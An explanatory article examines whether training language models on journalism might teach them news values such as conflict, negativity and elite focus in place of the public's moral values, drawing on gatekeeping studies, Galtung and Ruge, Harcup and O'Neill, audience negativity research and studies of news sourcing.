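# Does Training on Journalism Teach Language Models News Values Instead of the Public's Moral Values?

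## What the question asks

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large collection of existing text, including news. Journalists decide what becomes news by criteria that journalism scholars call news values, such as conflict, surprise and the involvement of powerful people. These are standards for judging whether an event is worth reporting, not moral values, and an event can be worth reporting without being important, typical or wrong.

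The hypothesis is that models confuse news values with moral values. A model trained on a lot of journalism might judge conduct by the standards journalists use to choose stories. It might treat a public accusation as the normal way to deal with a colleague's mistake, because newspapers report accusations but seldom report private conversations. Or it might rate a politician's small lie as worse than a long-running failure that nobody argues about. If most people in a survey judged these cases differently, the model would have moved away from the public's moral values and toward standards that perhaps nobody, including journalists, holds.

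### How a model is trained

The first and largest stage is pretraining. Software gives the model the opening of a document and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the text that came next. The document can be almost anything. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions books, news articles, computer code and forum conversations. The whole body of text is the corpus, and engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also published a shorter version for lay readers. That version, *The persona selection model*, compares the pretrained model to a very sophisticated autocomplete.

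This procedure scores a model only on how well it predicts the text, without marking any sentence as true, admirable or typical. If a corpus mentions plane crashes far more often than safe landings, a model that assigns a higher probability to crashes will predict that corpus well.

Many developers do not disclose their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does, which makes its models a convenient reference for scale. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining a model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. They then trained it on another 100 billion tokens (less than 2% as many) chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. A further stage trained it to handle long documents.

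Those later stages resemble what researchers call continued pretraining, which is further training of an existing model on a chosen body of text. To study how newspapers affect a model, researchers can train an existing one on the output of one newspaper group, at a small fraction of the cost of building a model from nothing. The test is less direct, though, because news concentrated at the end of training may not affect a model in the same way as the same articles scattered through trillions of tokens.

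At this point the developer has a base model, which does little except continue text. A teaching page from the University of New Mexico shows how two versions of the same small model respond to the message "I'm feeling overwhelmed with work. What should I do?" The base version continues the message as text, since nothing in its training marked it as one side of a conversation. The other version has gone through post-training and responds like an assistant.

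Post-training uses example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards for good results. For the larger Olmo 3 model, post-training took about nine days, compared with about 47 days for everything before it. Some developers also use written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the character and values the company wants its models to have.

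The stages are not fully separate. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked reasoning into the 100-billion-token stage to prepare the model for post-training. So even a base model can reflect choices about how an assistant should behave, and researchers cannot treat it as a plain record of what people have written.

### What it means to have learned a norm

A learned norm here means a model's regular tendency to judge some conduct as right, wrong, acceptable or required. The definition concerns only output, so a model can have a learned norm whether or not it believes or cares about anything. One harsh answer to an oddly worded question does not count, because it does not show a regular tendency.

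A model can know about a norm without holding it. A good model can predict that a tabloid will call a minister's affair a disgrace, but this only requires knowledge of tabloids. Marks and colleagues give an example from fiction in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that David wants it too. A base model continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. To write that continuation, the model needs some representation of David's motives, but it doesn't need a view on whether he behaved well.

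Marks and colleagues build on this distinction. They propose that a model learns to simulate a huge cast of characters in pretraining, and that post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. If so, a model could imitate an outraged columnist perfectly while the Assistant shared none of the outrage. For the hypothesis about journalism to be true, the newsroom's standards must shape the Assistant's own judgements. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, but the distinction between imitating a judgement and making one holds even if the account is partly wrong.

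It is hard to apply, particularly to base models, which have no fixed persona. A base model's moral verdict may reflect whatever sort of writer the prompt suggested. Asking a finished model directly has problems as well. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations*, point out that answers shift with the wording of the prompt and that human norms may have leaked into the training data. Such a leak would complicate any comparison with the public, because a model that agrees with a well-known survey may only be repeating results that were in its corpus.

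### Three things that "values" can mean

News values are the criteria journalists use to choose which events to report. The teaching text *News Values* explains that journalists never hear of most events and turn only a small portion of the rest into stories. Scholars have drawn up several lists of these criteria, and *What is news?* (Harcup and O'Neill, 2017) revises one of the best known.

The moral views of journalists are what reporters and editors themselves believe is right or wrong. These include beliefs about the job, such as that somebody should keep watch on the powerful. A reporter can hold such views strongly and still spend the day on a story unrelated to them.

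Public morality is what a representative sample of a population says is right, wrong or important when surveyed. It may differ from what journalists believe, even about journalism. The American Press Institute treated this as an open question in its study of how far Americans support five core values of the profession.

A quarrel in an English village shows how the three can differ. In December 2020 the parish council of Handforth, in Cheshire, met by video call. Parish councils are the lowest tier of local government in England, and their meetings usually attract little attention. Jackie Weaver, the acting clerk, removed the chairman from the call after he challenged her authority, while councillors shouted and swore. Millions of people watched the recording, according to The Independent. The BBC's *The Handforth Parish Council meeting that went viral* described a meeting that "spiralled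 into chaos", with insults, laughter and ejections, and quoted Weaver as saying she had received "nothing but positive support".

The duller background to the meeting was months of infighting over whether a councillor had lost his seat under section 85 of the Local Government Act, which deals with members who stop attending. Local Government Lawyer's *Jackie Weaver did not have the authority to eject councillors* reports that investigators later concluded that Weaver had no power to mute or remove anyone, and that three councillors had breached the code of conduct. The three rejected the findings.

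By news values, the story is the shouting and the ejection, with video, and the argument over section 85 is much less newsworthy. The journalists' moral views make little difference to the coverage. A reporter who admired Weaver, one who thought she had overstepped and one who thought the affair unimportant could all have filed much the same piece.

Public morality is a third matter. Researchers could ask a representative sample whether an official may exceed her powers to stop people from abusing one another. The millions of views and the friendly messages to Weaver don't show what the public thinks about this, because they came from people who chose to watch or write.

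Suppose a model trains on all this coverage. It might come to overestimate how often parish councils descend into shouting. That factual error would come from reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. The model might also learn a norm, that whoever runs a meeting may throw out those who challenge her. But it could just as well learn that norm from the applause online as from anything a journalist selected, so it will be hard to trace a model's judgement back to news values in particular.

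### The claim in five premises

The full claim needs all five of these to be true:

1. Journalists select and write news by criteria other than moral importance.
2. The result departs from public morality as surveys measure it.
3. Journalism is a large enough part of training text to matter.
4. Models turn the departure into norms, and do not merely learn what news is like.
5. The effect survives post-training.

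Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. Editors could use criteria that have nothing to do with morality and still fill a paper with things their readers care about morally. There is reason to expect some overlap. An article in The Conversation argues that outlets need audiences, so they define as news the stories that attract one, with drama, conflict, good pictures and immediacy. If readers are drawn to accounts of conduct they condemn, the news will contain many such accounts. But people also look at things they do not think important. Only a comparison of news with surveys can show how far news coverage diverges from the public's moral concerns.

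"Large enough" in premise 3 depends on more than the number of articles. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, repeat documents that score well for quality, so a source can make up a larger share of the training data than of the web. It also depends on what else the corpus contains on a subject. Plenty of writing about friendship comes from outside newspapers, but newspapers may supply most of the writing about the conduct of parish councillors.

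The claim depends most on premise 4, which is also the premise most open to doubt. A news report describes other people's behaviour in a recognisable style, and a model could learn only the style and the facts. But at least one developer uses documents to shape conduct. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes training models on texts about the company's constitution and on fiction in which AI systems behave admirably. Anthropic explains in a longer account that it generated these texts to resemble ordinary pretraining documents. However, it wrote them to teach a character, and most of them concern AI. An article about a council row isn't written to teach a character, so Anthropic's practice makes premise 4 conceivable without making it likely.

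People who study these systems disagree about premise 5. The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* argues that post-training selects from a "normative prior", the moral tendencies a model acquired in pretraining. If so, a slant in those tendencies could well persist. Documents such as *Claude's Constitution* rest on the hope that developers can instead specify the values they want. Even so, Askell and colleagues allow that training may give a model flawed values by accident, and Anthropic has written elsewhere that associations in the training data ultimately shape the Assistant's personality.

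The consequences also depend on which premise is false. If only the fifth is false, the claim still holds for base models but matters little to people who use assistants. If only the third is false, the claim fails for ordinary models but still holds for a model deliberately trained on newspapers.

One experiment would test most of this. Researchers would train two models from scratch on equally large corpora that differ only in their share of journalism, then give both the same post-training. They would ask both models moral questions that a representative sample of the public has already answered, and check whether the model trained on more news differs more from the public, in the direction that news values would predict. No published study appears to have done this. It would be expensive, and whatever text replaced the journalism, such as fiction or forum posts, would have its own slants.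 The existing evidence covers one or two of the premises at a time.

### Why this is not a charge of political bias

Arguments about values in language models are often about whether the models lean left or right, and people have argued about journalists in the same way for much longer. Pew Research Center's *Framing the News* (1998) reported that critics, especially conservatives, pointed to how journalists vote and how few of them are religious. Others replied that conventions of fairness keep personal politics in check, or that professional leanings, such as a wish to look tough or an orientation toward conflict, overwhelm it. The claim about language models concerns these professional leanings.

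Coverage of the 2016 US presidential election illustrates the difference. *News Coverage of the 2016 General Election* (Patterson, 2016) used trained coders' ratings of the tone of reports in five newspapers and on five television newscasts. Excluding neutral reports, coverage of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump was 87% negative on topics that bear on fitness for office, such as policy, ethics and leadership. Patterson concluded that the real bias of the press is "a decided preference for the negative".

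Coverage of the two candidates' fitness for office was equally negative in tone, although Trump's general-election coverage as a whole was more negative than Clinton's (77% against 64%). The ratings do not show that the criticism was undeserved, and both candidates may have earned it. A check of the fitness coverage alone would find no partisan slant in its tone, but a model trained on it could still learn that people who run for office are generally unfit to hold it.

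The same gap appears when developers try to make a finished model fair. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be even-handed and to earn trust across the political spectrum. A model could meet that standard and still overstate how much of public life is conflict, as long as it did so equally for everyone.

The two charges overlap in one place. According to an essay from the Niskanen Center, reporters may find it easier to treat two candidates equally than to keep their own values out of how they choose and frame stories. If those values influence which stories they choose, news could depart from public morality for partly political reasons. So a model that is to the left of the public on immigration, for example, is weak evidence for the claim about news values, because journalists' own views could also explain it. A model that exaggerates the hostility between the parties is better evidence,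 but the exaggeration is only a factual mistake unless the model also starts to treat the hostility as acceptable.

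## How events become news

Premise 1 covers how journalists first choose events and then write stories about them. The research on how they choose concerns newsrooms, newspapers and audiences. It can show whether journalists choose by something other than moral importance, but not what a model learns from their choices.

### An editor and his reject box

Gatekeeping is the series of decisions by which a few of the many available events and statements become published news. The name comes from the social scientist Kurt Lewin, who observed that a news item travels along channels and must pass through gates, where a rule or a person lets it in or keeps it out. White examined one such person closely in *The "Gatekeeper"* (1964), first published in 1950.

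Mr. Gates, as White called him, was the wire editor of a morning newspaper in the American Midwest. He chose the national and international stories for the front page and its continuation pages from copy sent by three news agencies. For a week in February 1949, he put everything he rejected in a box by his desk. Each night, after finishing his pages, he went through the box and wrote on each piece why he had rejected it, if he could remember.

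Most researchers see only the news that appeared, so the contents of this box are unusually valuable. White measured the copy in column inches, and the last column below is calculated from his figures.

| Subject | Inches received | Inches used | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 205 | 63 | 31% |
| Farming | 301 | 78 | 26% |
| State politics | 565 | 88 | 16% |
| War | 480 | 72 | 15% |
| National politics | 1,722 | 205 | 12% |
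| Disasters | 405 | 44 | 11% |
| Crime | 527 | 41 | 8% |
| Human interest | 4,171 | 301 | 7% |
| All subjects, including some not shown | 11,910 | 1,297 | 11% |

Gates used disaster copy at his average rate and crime copy at a lower rate, and White thought he consistently avoided sensationalism. If editors simply preferred bloody stories, both rates should have been among his highest. But the study covered one editor for one week, and it measured inches of copy rather than events. The three agencies often sent rival versions of the same story, so a subject they all covered heavily would show a low rate of use even if Gates ran a story on every event.

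White concluded that the selection of news is highly subjective, and some of Gates's notes support this. Gates rejected one piece with "He's too Red" and admitted to a prejudice against "a publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome". But White's tallies suggest that many rejections were more routine. In 423 cases Gates judged the incident not worth reporting. In another 910 he gave reasons such as distance, a better version from another agency or, most often, lack of space. He might reject a story at eleven in the evening that he would have accepted at eight, because the page was already full.

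One of Gates's answers counts against premise 1, because it shows that he sometimes chose news for a moral purpose. When White asked whether the type of news affected his choices, Gates replied that a crime story carries a warning and that human interest stories "could set examples of conduct". He said he picked certain stories for their "warning, moral or lesson", although he didn't regard this as a test he applied.

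Later researchers doubted that editors like Gates had much influence on the mix of news. Gieber (1956) studied the editors who handled wire copy at 16 Wisconsin dailies. According to White, the study found that they were passive and did not examine the copy in a truly critical way. Whitney (1982) cites a study by Gold and Simmons of 24 Iowa dailies that took all their state, national and international news from a single Associated Press wire. Gold and Simmons ranked subjects by their share of the wire and by their share of the newspapers. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.915, where 1 would mean they were identical. Most of the preferences that formed the mix had therefore operated before the copy reached Iowa.

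Research therefore widened from individual editors to the organisations they work in. *The roots of a sociology of news* (Reese and Ballinger, 2001) contrasts White's study with Warren Breed's 1955 study of how news organisations teach reporters to follow policy. *The Gate Keeper* (Dimmick, 1974) describes the same shift from the bias of editors to their organisations. *News Values and Selectivity in the Construction of News* (O'Neill, 2017), which draws on the gatekeeping scholars Pamela Shoemaker, Tim Vos and Stephen Reese, later treats as a gatekeeper any journalist who lets an event into a production line of noticing, fact-gathering, interviewing, writing and editing.

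### Selection as a weighting

All these gates together have an effect that is easy to write down. Suppose events come in several kinds. Let pᵢ be the share of all events that are of kind i, and sᵢ the chance that an event of that kind becomes a story. Then the share of stories about that kind, nᵢ, is

nᵢ = pᵢsᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼsⱼ

The numerator multiplies how common a kind of event is by how readily journalists select it. The denominator adds up this product for every kind of event, so the shares sum to one.

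Suppose a town has 1,000 events in a month, 10 of which involve conflict. Journalists report each conflict with probability 0.5 and each other event with probability 0.005. On average, they publish 10 × 0.5 = 5 stories about conflict and 990 × 0.005 = 4.95 stories about everything else, so conflict makes up just over half of the news despite being only 1% of the events.

All of those stories could be accurate, and no journalist in the town needs to approve of conflict or think it matters more than the 990 other events. But a newcomer who treated the paper as a fair sample of events would still overestimate the rate of conflict fiftyfold. The mix of stories depends only on the ratio between the two chances, here 100 to 1, so a town with half as many reporters would get half as many stories in the same proportions.

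Small preferences at successive steps can multiply into a ratio of 100 to 1, which would sound extreme for any single editor. Galtung and Ruge (1965), in *The Structure of Foreign News*, count seven or eight steps between a foreign event and the printed page, from the reporter on the spot through several agency offices to the person who lays out the paper. If people at seven of those steps each favour conflict by 2 to 1, the combined preference is 2⁷, or 128 to 1. Galtung and Ruge proposed that something like this happens, with everyone along the chain selecting by much the same principles. The Iowa figures suggest, however, that some steps add very little.

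### Galtung and Ruge's twelve factors

Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge, peace researchers in Oslo, wanted to know how foreign events become news. They compared the world to a huge set of radio stations broadcasting at once, and asked which signals a listener turning the dial would stop at.

This gave them eight factors that they expected to hold in any culture. An event is more likely to become news if it:

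- unfolds in the time between two issues of the paper (frequency);
- is big enough to notice (threshold);
- has one clear meaning (unambiguity);
- is culturally close or relevant to the audience (meaningfulness);
- fits what people predict or want (consonance);
- is rare or unpredictable, within those limits (unexpectedness);
- belongs to a story already running (continuity);
- balances the other items on the page (composition).

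They added four factors that they thought made events more likely to become news, at least in the "northwestern corner of the world": a connection to elite nations, a connection to elite people, a cause in particular people's actions, and negative consequences.

Frequency, as a news value, means how well an event's duration fits the publication schedule. A murder begins and ends between two issues of a daily newspaper, so a reporter can tell the whole story the next day. Building a dam takes years, and the work goes unnoticed until somebody inaugurates the dam.

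Galtung and Ruge scored each event from 0 to 12, with one point per factor, and proposed three hypotheses. Additivity means that the higher an event scores, the more likely it is to become news. Complementarity means that an event low on one factor must make up for it on another. For example, a king's birthday can get into the paper, while an unknown person has to do something startling or terrible. Exclusion means that events low on every factor don't become news.

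Galtung and Ruge tested some of this on 1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers about crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. One prediction from complementarity was that coverage would be more negative the lower a person's rank. On a scale from −1 (all negative) to +1 (all positive), the scores for Britain were +0.39 for top leaders, −0.20 for other elite people and −0.33 for common people, and six of the nine national groups showed the same steady fall. They found no clear support for the parallel prediction that distant nations would get more negative coverage. Bednarek and Caple (2017) point out in *Delving into the Discourse* that Galtung and Ruge never tested additivity, having called it "almost too simple to mention".

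Galtung and Ruge could hardly have tested exclusion, because that requires a list of events that nobody reported, and they acknowledged that they had no baseline of what really happened. *International News*, a critique from 1974, argued that most later tests had the same gap and that the theory as a whole might be impossible to disprove. The theory is hard to disprove because, if an event needs six of the twelve factors to become news, there are 924 ways to score exactly six, and a researcher who starts from a published story will nearly always find one that fits.

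A baseline would also be hard to define. Galtung and Ruge remark that even sleep is something happening, and what people count as an event depends on their culture. Even deaths, which officials count, are hard to compare as events. Harcup and O'Neill ask which is bigger, twenty deaths in ten road accidents or five deaths in one rail crash. The road accidents killed more people, but an editor looking for a lead story may see them as ten small events and the rail crash as one large one.

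### Fifteen news values, and how often they appear

Harcup and O'Neill, who had both worked as journalists, started with published stories. In a 2001 study, they looked for Galtung and Ruge's factors in 1,276 page leads, the most prominent stories on their pages, from the *Sun*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Telegraph* in March 1999.

Harcup and O'Neill found a reference to something negative in 454 stories and to elite people in 588, though many of those people were soap stars, footballers and royals. Threshold, the factor closest to importance, appeared in only 173. They reported that they often found themselves asking, "What is this story doing here?" These findings are good evidence for premise 1, because editors had given these stories the best positions.

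They replaced the twelve factors with ten news values of their own and tested them on 711 page leads from ten British newspapers in November 2014. They took a week's issues of each paper, spread over the month so that no single big story would dominate. Both researchers coded every story and settled disagreements by discussion. For comparison, they also coded 25 of the year's most popular news stories on Facebook and Twitter. The resulting 2017 list has fifteen entries.

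| News value | What it covers | Page leads (of 711) | Popular on social media (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news | Death, injury, defeat, loss | 442 | 14 |
| Surprise | The unexpected or unusual, sharp contrasts | 345 | 16 |
| Entertainment | Sex, show business, sport, animals, humour | 332 | 17 |
| Follow-up | Subjects already in the news | 221 | 9 |
| The power elite | Powerful people, institutions and companies | 216 | 3 |
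| Relevance | Groups or nations that are familiar to the audience or influential with it | 209 | 8 |
| Magnitude | Many people affected, large potential impact, extreme behaviour | 165 | 7 |
| Celebrity | People who are already famous | 145 | 5 |
| Good news | Recoveries, breakthroughs, wins, celebrations | 137 | 5 |
| News organisation's agenda | Stories that suit the outlet's politics, business or campaigns | 51 | 2 |
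| Conflict | Arguments, splits, strikes, fights, wars | no count | no count |
| Drama | Escapes, searches, sieges, court cases | no count | no count |
| Exclusivity | Stories the outlet generated or obtained first | no count | no count |
| Audio-visuals | Arresting pictures, video or sound | no count | no count |
| Shareability | Stories likely to spread on social media | no count | no count |

The last five values have no counts because Harcup and O'Neill added them after the coding. The counts use the older definitions, in which bad news included conflict and entertainment included drama. One story could count toward several values.

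The list does not include moral importance. Magnitude is perhaps the closest item, and it appeared in fewer than a quarter of the leads.

A sceptic can reply that such lists describe finished stories. Reporters learn to write clear opening sentences, so a muddled event looks clear in print. Harcup and O'Neill noticed this in stories about NATO's bombing of Serbia, and dropped unambiguity from their list partly for that reason. They acknowledge that the values counted in finished stories may reflect how journalists treated a story as much as why they picked it.

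Sophia Peterson interviewed journalists at *The Times* of London and concluded that their criteria produce a picture of "erratic, dramatic and uncomplicated surprise", with many events that were negative or involved conflict. Ida Schultz watched Danish television journalists at work and found six dominant news values, including conflict. So journalists apply at least some of these criteria before anyone writes the story.

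Neither kind of study measures an event's chance of being selected, however, and without that, published pages can't show how strongly editors favoured bad news. Bad news appeared in 442 of the 711 leads, or 62%. By the weighting formula, editors would have had to favour bad events by about 1.6 to 1 to produce that figure if half of all candidate events were bad, but by about 31 to 1 if only 5% were.

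### Conflict, surprise and bad news

Conflict is the news value that matters most to the hypothesis about models, but it has the weakest numerical evidence. Harcup and O'Neill separated it from bad news only in 2017, after the journalism scholar Angela Phillips argued that it should be a value of its own. They cite a study of a local news site in which 31% of the most-viewed stories involved conflict and 76% were about somewhere nearby. Nobody in that study counted the site's unread stories or the town's unreported events, so the 50% in the invented example above should not be taken as an estimate.

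Surprise has a more predictable effect. If journalists prefer rare events, then the more ordinary an action is, the less likely they are to report it. A newspaper will not report that two neighbours settled a dispute over a fence, however often neighbours do this. This is one source of the reporting bias that researchers have looked for in models. But surprise is less common in the news than the press's reputation suggests. In the 1999 sample, Harcup and O'Neill found unexpectedness in only 276 of 1,276 leads, perhaps because so much news comes from diaries and prearranged events.

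Galtung and Ruge explain the prominence of bad news in several ways, none of which assumes that journalists are gloomy. Destruction is faster than construction, so a house can burn down between two issues of a newspaper but takes much longer to build. People agree more readily that an event is bad than that it is good. Setbacks are also more surprising in a society that takes progress for granted.

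Good news is also on the list. It appeared in 137 leads, and bad news outnumbered it by about three to one overall, though the ratio was about six to one in the *Guardian* and under two to one in the *Daily Express*. Whether a story counts as good or bad news also depends on who is judging. In 1999 the *Daily Mail* presented the new minimum wage as bad news for both employers and workers, while others welcomed it. Some of the bad news in these counts therefore reflects how journalists framed events when they wrote the stories.

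Still, good news of this sort does little to make coverage more representative of how people usually behave. The positive stories in the 1999 sample were about heroism, miracle recoveries, lucky escapes and prizes, which are as unusual as most disasters. Someone who learned about human conduct from them would hear about a man who pulled a stranger from a river, but not about the millions of people who gave somebody a lift to work.

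### What audiences respond to

Editors need readers, so the audience may be part of the explanation. For *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news* (2019), Soroka, Fournier and Nir showed real television news reports to 1,156 people in 17 countries on six continents. They measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal, and heart rate variability, which they used as a sign of attention. On average, people reacted more strongly to negative reports. The University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* adds that the difference was not statistically significant in every country and that individuals varied widely.

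The average effect was also small, at 0.042 in standardised units, according to Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues (2024) in *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir*. They repeated the skin conductance test on 97 people in the Netherlands with four of the original reports, including one about a town burning down in Peru and one about gorillas released into the wild. Their estimate was 0.019, in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.325). It also did not differ significantly from the original result, so the replication neither confirms nor overturns it. When asked, the Dutch participants said the positive reports had aroused them more.

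Evidence about what people do is stronger. Upworthy, an American website known for click-bait, used to show visitors different headlines for the same story at random and count the clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so one more negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39% to roughly 1.42%.

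Because each visitor saw a randomly chosen headline, the wording must have caused the difference. But every experiment compared headlines for the same story, so the results don't directly show which events editors choose to cover, and Upworthy was not a typical newsroom.

Headlines with more moral words got fewer clicks, and negative words raised clicks less when moral words accompanied them. This is evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, because moralising would not have helped an editor get more clicks, at least on this site. Words expressing sadness raised clicks, words expressing fear lowered them, and words expressing anger had no clear effect.

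Sharing may differ from clicking because, as Robertson and colleagues note, people share in public and click in private. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) warns that the greater sharing of negative articles would give journalists a reason to produce more negative content. Some evidence suggests that journalists respond to this kind of signal. Harcup and O'Neill cite an analysis of the five largest Dutch newspapers in which readers' clicks affected news selection.

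However, audiences don't want exactly what editors give them. The power elite featured in 30% of the newspaper leads in 2014 but in only three of the 25 stories (12%) popular on social media, where entertainment ranked first. Twenty-five stories is a tiny sample, and people sometimes share what they disapprove of. Even so, the gap is a reason not to assume that the news agenda simply reflects public taste.

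People may also add to the negative tilt when they pass stories on. *‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’* (2025), an article on storytelling in science communication, describes an experiment in which ambiguous events became negative as stories passed from person to person. Galtung and Ruge had similarly predicted that each person in the chain would exaggerate whatever made an item newsworthy.

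### Does selection depend on moral norms?

A defender of the press could object that much of this selection relies on morality. A minister's bribe is news partly because people think ministers should not take bribes. On this view, the news reflects many moral norms, and a reader could infer them from which acts journalists treat as shocking.

Galtung and Ruge argued that people agree on what bad events mean, which requires some shared standard of what is bad. Gates said that crime stories carry a warning. Premise 1 would therefore be false if it meant that moral judgement plays no part in the choice of news.

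But a shared norm only makes an event eligible to become news. Even if most people think twenty years of neglect in a care home is worse than the minister's bribe, the bribe scores much higher on Galtung and Ruge's factors. It took one afternoon, involved a powerful person and has an obvious culprit, while the neglect had no particular beginning and perhaps forty people share the blame. The bribe keeps this advantage until an inspector's report or a death turns the neglect into an event. Other stories involve no norm at all, such as a page lead in the 1999 sample about David Beckham's haircut.

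News also covers some moral norms more than others. Most people think it is wrong to murder and wrong to borrow money from a friend and never repay it. Murders are rare, serious and quick, so journalists report many of them. Unpaid debts between friends are common and small, so newspapers report almost none of them unless one of the friends is famous.

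## Whose voices and judgements the news carries

After choosing an event, a journalist decides whom to ask about it, what to stress and which words to use. A judgement can enter the story at any of these points. A report of a murder might give the views of a detective, a neighbour or the victim's brother, and they may disagree about whose fault it was. According to Premise 1, journalists make these decisions, like the choice of event, by criteria other than moral importance.

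### The powerful as subjects and as sources

Powerful people get into the news as subjects and as sources, but only being the subject counts as a news value. "The power elite", on Harcup and O'Neill's 2017 list, refers to the subject of a story, such as a minister who resigns. When a river floods a housing estate, the residents are the subject, but the reporter may take most of the facts from the council and the fire service. Harcup and O'Neill count access to sources as one of the newsroom routines that also affect which stories are selected, rather than as a news value.

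*Who Makes the News?* (Macharia, Dueñas Guzmán and Molina, 2025), the largest recent audit, covers both the subjects of news stories and their sources. It includes 30,049 stories published in 94 countries on 6 May 2025, and the 58,563 people in them. Volunteers noted whether each person was the subject, a spokesperson, an expert, an eyewitness, someone describing a personal experience or a stand-in for popular opinion. Politicians were the largest occupational group, followed by public servants, but this ranking combines subjects and sources.

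The audit focuses mainly on gender. Women were 23% of the experts in newspapers, radio and television, but 45% of the people who represented popular opinion. For lawyers, there is also a baseline outside the news. Women were 25% of the lawyers and judges in these stories, but 47% of lawyers in 11 countries, according to the International Bar Association. The two samples cover different countries, so the gap is only a rough estimate.

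The best comparison of how often journalists cite each type of source is an older study, *Sources in the News* (Tiffen, Jones and colleagues, 2014). It coded 29,809 stories from television, newspapers and news websites in nine countries, mostly from May and June 2010. The table gives each type's percentage of all the domestic sources that journalists cited.

| Country | Politicians | Public service | Courts | Outside experts | Public, celebrities and others |
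|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 39 | 4 | 8 | 23 | 14 |
| Italy | 37 | 4 | 13 | 13 | 15 |
| Colombia | 34 | 7 | 23 | 14 | 12 |
| South Korea | 32 | 13 | 8 | 23 | 8 |
| Japan | 31 | 9 | 15 | 17 | 12 |
| India | 30 | 12 | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Canada | 27 | 6 | 13 | 15 | 21 |
| United Kingdom | 27 | 6 | 21 | 15 | 12 |
| Australia | 21 | 8 | 16 | 19 | 12 |

Businesses and interest groups make up most of the remainder. The courts column includes some ordinary people, because it counts victims, defendants and witnesses as well as judges. The last column combines all other ordinary people with celebrities, and it exceeds 15% only in Canada. In stories about politics and policy, politicians made up 50% to 60% of sources everywhere except Australia, where they made up 37%.

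Computer scientists who classify sources in news text find a similar order. In *Don't quote me on that* (2021), academic sources were used most, followed by two kinds of government source, and victims and witnesses were among the least used. *FactAppeal* (2025) found that officials and experts each made up 19% of named sources. People directly involved in the events made up another 20%, and witnesses were much rarer.

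### Why reporters go to officials

Much of the explanation is practical. A newsroom needs a steady supply of usable facts every day, and a police force or a ministry has staff whose job is to provide them. The sociologist Mark Fishman, whom Tiffen and colleagues quote, called this the principle of bureaucratic affinity: only other bureaucracies can meet the needs of a news bureaucracy. Press offices save reporters further work by sending them material they can use almost unchanged.

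Independent investigation is expensive by comparison. O'Neill cites an argument from economics that newspapers do so little of it because one of its main benefits is deterring corruption, and they can't sell stories about corruption that never happened.

Deadlines have the same effect, because a press officer answers the phone at once, while a reporter may need a day to find the right tenant to interview. *Identifying Informational Sources in News Articles* (2023) found that early versions of an online article tend to have fewer sources, and that journalists add about two with each new version. The Santa Barbara News-Press reports that 57% of stories quoted nobody in a review of more than 950 from five local outlets in its Californian county.

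Officials and experts also lend a story credibility. An editor who would query a stranger's estimate of fire damage will usually accept the fire chief's. Reporters also have a legal reason to rely on official sources. In England, somebody who repeats a defamatory allegation can generally be sued as if they had made it, but the law usually protects fair and accurate reports of parliamentary debates, court hearings and many official notices. A reporter can therefore print an accusation made in court with much less risk than the same accusation from a neighbour.

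None of these reasons has much to do with whose moral view deserves a hearing. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026) cites interviews in which journalists said that readers' complaints occasionally gave them leads but often didn't develop into publishable accounts. It also cites a study that found that the people and organisations health journalists mentioned on social media early in the Covid-19 pandemic were mostly other news outlets, other health journalists and public health officials.

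### Primary definers and indexing

*Policing the Crisis* (1978), a study of alarm over mugging in Britain by the sociologist Stuart Hall and four colleagues, argues that the people quoted in the news don't all have the same chance to say what a story is about. In their account, this bias comes from the rules journalists follow to be impartial. Those rules lead journalists to look for authoritative statements, so they go first to the police, the courts and ministers. Hall and colleagues called these institutions primary definers, because the first authoritative account sets the terms in which everybody else has to argue. If the police describe a wave of muggings, for example, a criminologist who thinks street robbery is nothing new has to start by answering the police.

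The theory probably makes official control sound too complete. Philip Schlesinger and Howard Tumber studied how sources compete for coverage and found that campaigners and rival agencies also worked to get their own accounts accepted. Journalists have some control as well. *Politics of Questions in News* (2026) examined French-language news from 2023 and 2024 and found that about three quarters of the questions were in the journalist's own voice, and that sources more often answered questions than asked them. This doesn't settle how much control journalists have, because a reporter can put in her own words a question that the police first raised.

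In 1990, the political scientist Lance Bennett made a narrower claim that is easier to test. His indexing hypothesis is that the range of views in the news follows the range among officials and leading politicians, so when they agree, criticism mostly disappears from the news, even if many citizens object. Tiffen and colleagues cite the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when there was a powerful consensus in Washington and coverage was much less probing.

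A little arithmetic gives an idea of how far this could move the news from public opinion. Let w be the share of quoted voices that belong to officials, e the share of officials who object to some policy, and p the share of the public who do. If the other people quoted resemble the public, the share of quoted voices that object is

we + (1 − w)p

Suppose 30% of the public think a way of treating prisoners is wrong, no official says so, and four in five of the quoted voices are officials. Then only 6% of the voices in the news (0.2 × 30%) will object. If 30% of officials objected too, the news would match the public exactly, however often journalists quoted officials. Indexing therefore gives premise 2 some support where politicians agree with one another but the public disagrees with them, and little elsewhere.

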